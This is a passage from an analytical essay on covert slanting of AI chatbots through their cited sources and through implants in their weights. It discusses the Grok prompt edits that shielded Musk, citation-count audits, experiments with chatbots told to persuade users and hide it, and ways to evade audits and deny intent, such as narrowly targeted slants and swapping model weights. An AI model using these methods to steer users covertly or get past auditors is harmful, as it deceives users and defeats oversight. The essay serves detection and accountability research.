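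Outsiders discovered that Grok was looking for Elon Musk's views because its search text named him, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was slanted. Willison reproduced the search on his first attempt with a $22.50 subscription, and others could post recordings of their own attempts.

Had xAI hidden the searches, Willison would have seen only the word "Israel", an answer many people would give. Howard would still have had his 64 citations, a strong hint for anyone who read the list. If xAI had hidden the citations too, an outsider would have had to ask many questions on which Musk's position was known, and ask each one several times because the answers varied from run to run. This would have shown a correlation with Musk's opinions, but not whether it came from training, instructions or sources.

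The display showed the queries that the model wrote and the pages that came back, but not how those pages were selected or ranked. If someone had instead raised the rank of pages that agreed with Musk, users would have seen an ordinary query about the conflict and a plausible set of results. Grok 4 is good evidence that displayed searches can expose a slant in the queries, but it provides no evidence about slants in the index or the ranking.

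### How often readers open the links

Readers can at least check an answer by following its citations, but few do. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview. The study matched clicks only against the first three links in each AI Overview, so it would have missed clicks on sources further down.

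The figure for ChatGPT is higher but still low. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Among households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no such visit in the ten months. The monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% while OpenAI was extending search to more users.

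It's hard to tell from the 5.4% how often users check answers. Many sessions involved no web search, so the user may have had no link to open, and the rate among answers with links is probably higher. But a person who follows a link to a shop or a software tool isn't necessarily checking anything. The data also omit visits whose origin the browser did not pass on.

People seem to check references slightly more often when they know researchers are watching. In the user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's readers were the most engaged of any system tested, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high on most systems, including some with less accurate references.

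Survey results are more encouraging. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source, while only 9% used chatbots for news. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the share among those users at 42%. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember their habits and like to give answers that reflect well on them. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to say that they clicked to verify a story or learn about its source. People who rely on chatbots for news may check more than the average user, but nobody has compared their answers with their browsing.

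Opening every link would help readers more against an implant than against slanted sources. If an implant makes the model argue against rent control whatever sources it retrieves, a tenant who opens a balanced set of links will find pages that don't fit the answer. But sources the operator has slanted will support the answer, and each page she reads will make her more confident in it. To find the slant, she would have to search outside the chatbot for what it left out.

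### Whether people notice the steering

The best measurement of whether users notice steering comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

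Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What the participants used | How it favoured sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
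| Chatbot | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot | Instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot | Instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot | Instructions to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The difference between 61.2% and 22.4% reflects the chatbots' instructions, not their sources. The persuading chatbot used the same kind of search on the same catalogue as the neutral one, but it praised the sponsored books, described the others flatly or with caveats, and fitted its pitch to the user. This is neither slanted retrieval nor a weight-level implant, though an implant could presumably produce the same talk without any instruction for an auditor to find.

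The chatbot that only changed the order of the books comes closest to slanted retrieval. With it, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, which is above chance but not reliably different from the rate for the search page. Reordering is a mild slant because participants still saw the other books, which a filter would have removed, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly or how covertly a filtered source list would steer users.

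These results bear on the tension between the first two premises, that slanting is strong enough to be worth doing and that people seldom notice it. In the four conditions without labels, participants chose sponsored books more often than chance by 2.4, 6.8, 20.7 and 41.2 percentage points, and detection scores rose in the same order, from 2.9% to 17.9%. Low detection under mere placement may mean only that there was little to detect. But noticing rose slowly, and even with the strongest persuasion only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. When the model had instructions to hide its purpose, 14.6% did, and participants still chose sponsored books at twice the chance rate.

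The scores also suggest that users' complaints are a less reliable sign of placement than of persuasion. Among participants who reported bias, those steered by persuasion were right about 80.1% of the books they identified as promoted. Under placement, the figures were 24.4% for the search page and 37.6% for the chatbot. Dividing each detection score by the matching figure suggests that roughly 12% of search-page users and 10% of chatbot users suspected bias under placement. Most of the books they identified were wrong, so an operator who received such complaints could dismiss them in good faith.

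*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), posted in August, is the closest test on people of steering through sources. This preregistered experiment measured attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Participants were randomly assigned search results biased for or against the system, with accompanying messages that were either neutral or highly flattering. The biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. These results help fill the gap left by the stance-poisoning experiment, which showed a change only in the answers.

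Participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the bias and the flattery, so a slant may work best on policies that few people have thought about. Those who held the "machine heuristic", roughly the assumption that a machine is more objective than a person, were more susceptible to the biased content. Oddly, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible. The experiment has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it compared two opposite slants, so it doesn't show how far either moved people from a neutral starting point. Its abstract reports participants' attitudes but not how many noticed the bias.

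That leaves a gap in the evidence for the second premise. Salvi and colleagues measured whether people noticed the slant, but their strong effects came from instructions. The voting experiment steered people through sources, but its reported results don't cover whether they noticed. Researchers could close the gap by giving people answers written from balanced and one-sided document stores, asking whether the answers seemed slanted, and recording who opened the links.

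### What outsiders can learn by counting citations

A single reader sees only a few answers, but researchers, journalists and analytics firms can collect thousands and look for patterns. Some slants show up quickly. A source list as narrow as Truth Search AI's is obvious after seven questions, and analytics firms spotted the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit within days. Large samples can also reveal patterns that no single answer shows. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions to four chatbots and ran the cited pages through a detector of machine-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated.

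Smaller tilts are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because the same question brings up different sources each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked three search chatbots 200 questions on each of three consumer topics every day for nine days. In one sample of ChatGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (95% interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%), so the apparent lead could be noise. Sielinski, who works for IQRush, a company that measures AI visibility, concludes that differences of less than 5 to 7 points could usually be noise.

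Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so an auditor must ask four times as many to halve it. On Sielinski's figures, 800 questions would lower the threshold to about 3 points, and 3,200 would lower it to about 1.5. These estimates assume that the questions behave like independent draws, but his ChatGPT data did not always fit that assumption.

Waiting for more data creates another problem, because the sources change on their own. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week windows and looked at which pages of a website were cited. Within a single window, between 63% and 67% of the variation was repeatable. Two weeks later, ChatGPT's citations still shared 40% of it, and ten weeks later only 14%. An auditor who compares July with September will find different sources whether or not anyone has slanted them.

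The tenant's single answer is far too small a sample for such counts to detect a slant, so her four-to-one list is no evidence of one. If a fair search picked each of five cited pages by tossing a coin between the two sides, at least four would land on the same side 37.5% of the time (12 in 32), and all five would do so 6.25% of the time.

Slanted citations are easier to detect over many questions. If an auditor asks 100 questions about rent control, collects 500 citations and finds 60% of them on one side, the result is about 4.5 standard errors from an even split, and chance is a poor explanation. With 10 questions and 50 citations, the same 60% is only 1.4 standard errors from even. Some pages recur from answer to answer, so the citations aren't independent and an auditor would need more of them than if they were.

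An audit of 200 questions would not detect a slant confined to one of them. If someone changed the sources for the tenant's question from evenly divided to entirely one-sided, the overall share of citations on that side would rise only from 50% to 50.25%. Audits of this kind give each question equal weight, however many users ask it, so a slant on a popular question could reach a great many people and still go undetected.

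These calculations also make the auditor's task look easier than it is, because they treat an even split as the right standard when there is no neutral set of sources to measure against. Most counts are also of websites, so they can miss a slant that may lie in the choice of articles. A controller who selected only articles against rent control from a dozen well-known newspapers could leave each newspaper's share of the citations looking normal. To detect this, an auditor would have to sort the cited pages by which side they support, as the balancing method in the stance-poisoning experiment does.

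Exclusion is the hardest thing to see from outside, and whether counting citations can reveal it depends on how often the source is normally cited. A newspaper that normally receives 5% of the citations on a topic would almost never be missing from 500 of them by chance, so its absence would suggest that it was blocked. A local tenants' organisation that normally receives 0.1% of the citations on rent control would be missing from 500 of them about 61% of the time even if nobody blocked it. An auditor would need about 3,000 citations before its absence became statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Synthetic Sources?* found that the chatbots it audited cite many websites only rarely, so small sources like this are common.

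## How slanted sources let a controller deny intent

Counting citations can show that a chatbot's sources lean to one side, but not why. A controller can accept the count and still say the slant was unintentional. The argument for slanting sources depends on the assumption that outsiders can seldom disprove that claim.

A skew is deniable when innocent explanations fit the evidence about as well as guilt does. Honest and dishonest controllers can offer the same explanations, so an outsider can learn little from a deniable skew about whether the controller is honest.

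### Innocent reasons for a one-sided source list

If, across hundreds of questions about rent control, four-fifths of the pages a chatbot cites argue against it, the operator can offer at least six explanations.

The search may have ranked pages by relevance. A landlords' association with research staff will probably publish more pages that match people's questions than a tenants' group run by volunteers. The operator or its supplier may also hold licences from some publishers and not others. Reddit, for instance, has data deals with OpenAI and Google, each reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million. Some publishers keep AI companies out by blocking crawlers or opting out. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority now requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features in search. A spam filter may remove small sites that resemble mass-produced ones. The company that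 supplies the search index may have changed it without telling anyone. An employee may have changed a setting by mistake.

Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for the way ordinary product decisions at AI companies, such as which sources to retrieve, which reference works to maintain and which datasets to buy, gradually change what people read without their being able to see it. One of their examples is Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, which appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026. An analysis of more than 34,000 of its pages found that it had neither accepted nor rejected any corrections in over three months. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other systems have kept citing it, about 356,000 times by one estimate. Its articles still describe SpaceX as a company that has not yet gone public. Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI and has no obvious reason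 to want that error, so neglect explains it much better than design does.

Their other main example, the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, is weaker evidence of innocence, because calling it routine is a judgement about what OpenAI probably intended. That uncertainty would let OpenAI deny any intent to steer ChatGPT, whether or not it had any.

Each innocent explanation does imply something that an auditor can look for.

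| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| Relevance ranking | Another search engine, given the same queries, returns a similar lean |
| Licences | The licensed publisher gains on every topic, starting around the date of the deal |
| Blocked crawlers | The site is missing on every topic, and its own settings refuse the crawler |
| Spam control | Low-quality sites on both sides of the dispute lose ground |
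| The supplier's index | Other products that use the same supplier show the same lean |
| An employee's mistake | The company can show who made the change and when, and undoes it on learning of it |

Outsiders can run some of these checks without the controller's help. If a tenants' organisation is missing from answers about rent control but appears normally in answers about damp or deposits, neither a blocked crawler nor licensing explains its absence. Relevance is harder to test, because search engines differ so much that a second one may lean differently for unrelated reasons.

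### How much a skew should raise suspicion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a suspicion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence is deniable when it is about as likely to appear whether or not the controller slanted the sources on purpose. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the controller did so divided by its probability if the controller did not, is then close to 1. The odds of intent after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) therefore stay close to the odds before seeing it (the prior odds).

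In an example with invented numbers, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator slants its sources on purpose, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds a skewed set of citations. She would expect to find such a set in 80% of cases if the operator slanted its sources on purpose, since some slants are too mild to show, and in 50% of cases from ordinary causes alone, because source skew is common. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds rise to 1.6 to 9 and the probability to about 15%.

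Suppose she had instead found a recorded instruction to drop sources critical of the operator's owner. If deliberate slanting leaves such a record half the time, and an innocent operator's system contains one in 5 cases out of 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. The odds of deliberate slanting become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%.

| Evidence | If deliberate | If innocent | Ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
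|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed citations | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| A skew found only on questions about the owner | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |
| A recorded instruction to drop the owner's critics | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 92% |

Collecting more citations doesn't help her much. With 500 citations instead of 50 she can rule out chance, but the licence, the spam filter and the supplier's index remain as innocent explanations. She also can't multiply the ratio each time she finds a skew on another topic. Five independent findings would give 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, and raise the probability to 54%, but a single licence could skew all five topics at once, so the later findings add little to the first.

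A narrow skew is harder to explain away than a broad one. A spam filter is unlikely to affect only questions about the owner, so the second row of the table gives the auditor much stronger evidence of intent than the first, even though fewer deliberate slants would take that form.

Her initial estimate matters as much as the evidence. If she had put the chance of deliberate slanting at 1%, even the recorded instruction would raise it only to about 50%.

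### Grok and the sources critical of Musk

In February 2025, users found an instruction of this kind in Grok. xAI had released Grok 3 the week before, and its answers were already embarrassing the company's owner, Elon Musk. The journalist Isaac Saul had asked Grok to check Musk's last 1,000 posts on X, and it rated 48% accurate, 30% misleading and 22% false (Latin Times, 2025). Grok had also told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, and xAI responded with an instruction that stopped it from commenting on such cases.

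On 23 February an X user who posts about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of another instruction, which VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls pointed out that it came from the part of the prompt about search results. The instruction was easy to extract. According to eWeek, a user got it by asking Grok who was the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and telling it to "print out all instructions" it followed in finding sources.

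xAI confirmed the instruction the same day. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Igor Babuschkin, the company's cofounder and head of engineering. He said that an employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". xAI had reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, he said, and "Elon was not involved at any point."

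A controller can deny intent by saying that nobody meant to slant the sources, or by saying that somebody did, but not on the controller's behalf. xAI, through Babuschkin, immediately conceded that the slant was deliberate and relied on the second denial. It could hardly have called the slant an accident, because the slant came from a sentence that named two people, which a ranking method or licence could not have produced.

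Nobody has disproved that denial, and nobody outside xAI has confirmed it. xAI did not name the employee, so reporters could not ask them who wanted the change. The motive is also unclear. The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* notes that users had been using Grok to shame Musk, but leaves open whether the change was meant to stop them. Either a loyal employee or a manager might have acted on that motive alone.

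Bayes' rule also gives a sense of how strong such a statement is as evidence. Suppose someone thinks, before hearing from xAI, that there is a 30% chance the company's leadership wanted the change. A company would blame a lone employee in perhaps 90% of cases where the employee did act alone and 70% of cases where leadership wanted the change. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so the 30% falls to 25%. These numbers are again invented, but a statement that both innocent and guilty companies would usually make can't change an outsider's estimate much.

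Other parts of xAI's account are easier to check. xAI does seem to have reversed the change, since Grok answered the same questions from Fortune by saying that Musk does amplify disinformation. The claim that xAI keeps its prompts open was only half true. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt contained an order never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against including it in answers by accident. The company's controls also looked weak. The Decoder reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went out, and Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could edit Grok's prompt without review.

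Babuschkin's confirmation made the evidence much stronger, because chatbots sometimes invent things about their own instructions and a printed prompt proves little by itself. If a chatbot invented such a line in 5% of innocent cases, the likelihood ratio in the table would fall from 100 to 10, and the probability from 92% to about 53%. By confirming the line, xAI gave up the defence that the model had made it up.

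### What happened when no instruction came to light

Two months later, Grok's answer changed again. According to The Decoder, it had been naming Trump and Musk when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, but by 13 April 2025 it answered that the biggest source was hard to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer, even when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification.

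The inference is reasonable but far from conclusive. A change that affects two models at once is more likely to lie in instructions or sources they share than in their separate weights, though xAI could have retrained both. The shared change could also be a general rule against naming individuals in answers to loaded questions, which many companies would think prudent. The Decoder reported no instruction and no admission from xAI. The outcome suited Musk about as well as the February instruction had, but this time xAI did not need to blame anyone, because no one could produce a written instruction.

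Written instructions exposed xAI again in May. For several hours Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change dictated an answer instead of filtering sources, so it was not slanted retrieval, but xAI's defence was much the same as in February. This time the company blamed nobody in particular, saying only that someone had circumvented its code review. It promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

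A second unauthorised change within three months makes the lone-employee account less convincing, but doesn't refute it. The company may be unable to control who edits its prompts, or its managers may tolerate the edits. The promised checks would make a third change harder to explain, because a company that reviews every change can't plausibly claim that one was unauthorised.

By July xAI was giving one such instruction openly. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) he had vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". PolitiFact describes an update to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Because xAI published the instruction, it was not covert. But a controller who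 says publicly which sources he distrusts can't count on outsiders to believe it is a coincidence when those sources later go missing, because his statements raise the prior probability that the change was deliberate. If they led an auditor to start at 40% instead of 10%, the same skewed citations, with their likelihood ratio of 1.6, would take her to 52%.

### Denials for a lean in the weights

The obvious way to deny an implant is to say that the model learned its slant from the web. Grok's record makes this more believable. Grok 3's output named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation, and The Decoder mentions earlier research in which Grok 2 leaned further left than ChatGPT. xAI had no reason to plant either tendency. If training can accidentally give a model leanings its owner dislikes, it can also accidentally give it ones the owner likes.

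A developer could also attribute a chatbot's slant to private training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Klonick and DiResta describe Google's $10 million bid in August 2026 for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages. The sale was not yet final, and nobody outside Google knows how it would use the material. But companies sell their internal email only when they fail, so a model trained on such records might learn how businesses operate largely from ones that collapsed.

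The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, whether or not the provider intended this.

An always-active lean in the weights therefore seems about as deniable as a skewed source list. If ordinary training produces a lean of that strength half the time, the ratio is 1.6 again. The purpose of a conditional implant is harder to deny, because ordinary web pages seem unlikely to teach a model a tendency as specific as the one in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. An auditor who found such a tendency would be close to the 92% case. The developer would have to give up the denial of purpose, as xAI did, and say that an outsider had poisoned the training data.

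A developer that blames an outsider for an implant may be impossible to refute, but it would be admitting that a stranger had tampered with its product. Customers would want to know what else the stranger had changed, and some would stop using the model. A company that blames its search supplier for a shift in citations admits to almost nothing and would not have to withdraw its chatbot.

Blaming a lone employee is also less convincing for an implant. In February one person could change Grok's behaviour by adding a sentence to a prompt, but changes inside a model usually take more work. Platformer's example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic openly made obsessed with the San Francisco bridge by finding the part of the model that represented the bridge and amplifying it. Training a hidden tendency into a model is a different method, but it also takes planning and testing,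 so few people would believe that someone did it as a hasty favour.

On the other hand, a prompt may state its purpose in plain English, while nobody can read a purpose directly from the weights. A controller can deny intent most easily when the slant lies in rankings or filters that also have a commercial reason, and least easily when someone has written down whom the slant protects. The third premise of the argument for slanting is therefore too broad. Slanting has a clear advantage over a conditional implant, but its main advantage over an always-active lean is that the controller can make excuses more easily.

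Researchers could test whether people believe these excuses. They could show participants the same skewed answers, attribute them to a supplier, an employee, the training data or a hacker, and ask how likely it is that the company intended the skew.

### When supplier and operator are different companies

When several companies share the work of running a chatbot, any of them could be responsible for a slant in its sources. Suppose a skewed set of citations raises the probability of a deliberate slant to 15%, and the search provider, the developer and the operator are equally likely to be behind it. The probability that any particular one of them did it is then only 5%. An instruction in the operator's own system prompt would narrow the list of suspects in a way that slanted search results do not.

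Each company can also shift responsibility to another. The developer can say that it only supplies the tool, and the operator can say that it relies on the supplier's search. Truth Search AI came close to this, since the supplier said it couldn't see its customer's settings and the customer didn't answer questions. Klonick and DiResta contrast such systems with older gatekeepers such as newspapers, which were never neutral either but whose readers could at least tell whose judgement they were getting.

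Buyers have the same problem. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on how American federal agencies should buy language models, acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators. These sellers know less about a model than its developer does, and they depend on the developer's cooperation to learn more. That warning makes sense for weights, but the operator who writes a list of permitted websites usually knows best what is on it and why. An agency that put all its questions to the developer could miss a slant that its own reseller had added.

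The memo partly covers this. Agencies that want more assurance may ask a vendor that didn't develop the model to disclose any controls it has added that modify outputs, such as system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. The examples don't include lists of allowed or blocked domains, though an agency could reasonably treat these as filters. Agencies could also ask for product features that show where an answer came from.

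### Duties that turn on intent

Whether denying intent protects a controller legally depends on the rule. The American memo carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order's neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompted them or can readily see them. A vendor accused of slanting outputs could therefore answer that the slant was unintentional. An operator that only rents a model might also argue that it isn't a developer, although the memo applies to any language model that an agency buys.

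The order's other principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and objective when users ask for facts or analysis, and does not mention intent. One-sided documents would be hard to judge under this principle, since every claim may be true while the selection is far from objective.

The memo requires agencies to write the relevant requirements into contracts so that they have grounds to terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that removes a slant as soon as someone finds it would therefore probably keep its contract, whatever it had intended. The rules don't bind national security systems, and they lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Agencies are already applying them, and an acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) sets out the duty to include both principles in new solicitations and orders.

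European law relies less on intent. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The Commission concludes in its guidelines that intent is sufficient to meet this condition but not necessary. It also cites a ruling under EU consumer law that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A controller therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that every source was genuine and that nobody meant any harm.

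The ban also requires that the distortion appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and that it cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The ban probably wouldn't cover a slanted answer about rent control, but it might cover sources that steered savers into a ruinous investment. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. To use this exception, the company has to show what precautions it took, and saying that nobody intended the harm is not enough.

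In Britain, the CMA has placed a duty on Google alone. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so. As the CMA summarises it, the requirement does not depend on intent. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) adds that Google must treat its own services like those of its competitors, and must comply by 17 December 2026. The duty does not cover advertisements, and Google may be exempt for up to six months where it needs to test new features on live users.

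Two provisions in the CMA's formal notice affect how easily Google can deny intent. If Google departs from the regulator's interpretation of the duty, it must show that its approach still complies, so an unexplained ranking counts against Google rather than the complainant. The notice also gives publishers a way to dispute manual exclusions from Google's index, which are harder to blame on the algorithm because a person made the decision.

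The EU's Digital Services Act may reach further into chatbots. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act on 31 August 2026, making it the first chatbot with that status. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that apply from January 2027, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. OpenAI will have to assess risks arising from its service's design and functioning, so a skew that nobody intended still counts. Vermeulen and Lemoine think this assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and the effect on media pluralism, which the act names as a risk of its own.

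The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the chat function might count as a related system that the risk assessment must cover, and that the assessment could extend from training data to the ranking of outputs. If the Commission disagrees, the duties would still cover a slant in ChatGPT's sources, whatever its cause, but might not cover the same slant in the weights when ChatGPT answers without searching.

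## Control over when a slant applies and who receives it

The fourth premise of the argument for slanting is that a controller can choose when a slant applies and who receives it. A slant that lasts two weeks or reaches a single city gives people less to notice, so this control helps before anyone has noticed the slant, while deniability helps afterward.

Suppose the landlords' association wants a chatbot to discourage rent control only in a city that is about to vote on it, and only until the vote. An operator who agreed to help could block the tenants' organisations from the retrieval results of users in that city, then lift the block afterwards. An implant would have to recognise the city and the date from the model's input, and it would stay in the model after the vote unless someone removed it.

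### A changed setting and a changed model

Operators generally send their list of allowed or blocked websites with each request, so a new list takes effect from the next question. Changing the weights takes more work because the developer has to prepare training examples, train the model on them, test whether the change worked and whether it broke anything else, and load the new weights onto the servers that answer users. xAI's changes to Grok show the difference in speed. By its own account, xAI withdrew the February 2025 instruction about Musk's critics as soon as users pointed it out, and in July 2025 it changed the system prompt before a fix to the model was ready.

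A developer that runs its own model can narrow the gap by keeping two sets of weights, one altered and one not, and switching between them. Forethought thinks that if a company doesn't reliably prevent such swaps, the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI is probably to replace a widely used model with one that someone has separately trained or prompted to be loyal. It suspects that the leading AI companies don't reliably prevent them now. Swapping the original back in would presumably be just as quick. For these companies, slanted retrieval therefore has less of an advantage than the time needed to retrain a model suggests, though the altered copy still has to be trained and tested beforehand.

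Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies on other people's machines. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that people adapt open-weight models and pass on the results without the training data. An implant in such a model may keep working for as long as anyone runs a copy, even if the principal now wants it to stop.

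### Reddit's fall in August 2026

The clearest example of a sudden change in a chatbot's sources is the drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit. Promptwatch's average fell from 3.83% to 0.52%, a relative decline of 86.4%. *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026) describes two separate drops, one on 8 August from the high 3s to the mid 2s and a sharper one on 14 August to below 1%. Most of the decline took less than a week.

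ChatGPT also began to search differently on 8 August. The share of its background searches confined to a single website rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in one day, and the average number of queries per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. The single-site share then stayed at 16% to 17%, so this change alone doesn't explain the sharper drop six days later.

Promptwatch called the size of the drop provisional and said it couldn't rule out a fault in its own data collection, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A second company's figures make a simple fault less likely. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 88.9% between 9 August and 16 August, based on 425,000 prompts in three markets. Axios also reports that Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode, a chatbot-style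 search, over the same period as Promptwatch's figures.

One theory blamed Microsoft's Bing, which many in the search industry had assumed supplied ChatGPT's results. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* reports a test of the theory. Bing returned no Reddit pages for any of six queries, including one for tips on selling through Whatnot, an online marketplace. But ChatGPT fetched 71 pages for the Whatnot query, 48 of them from Reddit, and gave Reddit six of its eight citations. Four days earlier, on the same account, it had fetched 84 Reddit threads for a question about customer-support software and cited none of them. Evidently ChatGPT could still reach Reddit, and something after the search kept Reddit out of the citations for the software question. The test covered only four queries on one account, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is.

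A general preference for original sources would fit the longer trend. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, published by Search Engine Journal, reports figures from Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company. Between March and September 2026, the share of American ChatGPT answers that cited Reddit fell from 19.1% to 2.3%, and Wikipedia's share fell from 14.1% to 2.9%. PubMed, the medical research index, rose from 64th to fourth among the most-cited sites, while the health site WebMD fell from 18th to 79th. Ahrefs adds questions to its sample over time, but it found the same directions of change among about 25,000 questions that appeared in both months.

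OpenAI's commercial interests would also fit part of the trend. Ahrefs also found that, among the 200 most-cited sites, publishers with OpenAI licences increased their share of citations from 7.5% in March to 15.8% in July, then fell to 12.5% in late September, according to Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026). But Reddit also has a deal with OpenAI, so a simple preference for licensed partners would not explain why its citations fell.

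OpenAI has not explained the change. Willison tried but could not determine whether someone had altered ChatGPT's system prompt to discourage the use of Reddit. His post also quotes a notice from OpenAI that it was updating GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by paying subscribers, to be more reliable with facts, so new weights may have contributed to the fall. Something similar may have happened in March, when the average number of sources per answer fell across all ChatGPT's models around the release of GPT-5.3, according to Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3*. When a company changes its model and its search at about the same time, outsiders can't easily tell which change affected the citations.

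The Reddit episode is good evidence that a major source can lose most of its citations in days without public explanation. It is weaker evidence that someone caused the drop through a retrieval setting, and no evidence that anyone wanted to steer users.

Such a fall can also reverse. After Reddit's earlier collapse to about 2% in September 2025, Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* put it at 11.97% of ChatGPT's American citations in January and February 2026, second only to Wikipedia. The recovery may be smaller than those figures suggest, because trackers use different questions. Promptwatch measured Reddit's share at only 3.2% in September 2025.

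### What it takes to remove an implant

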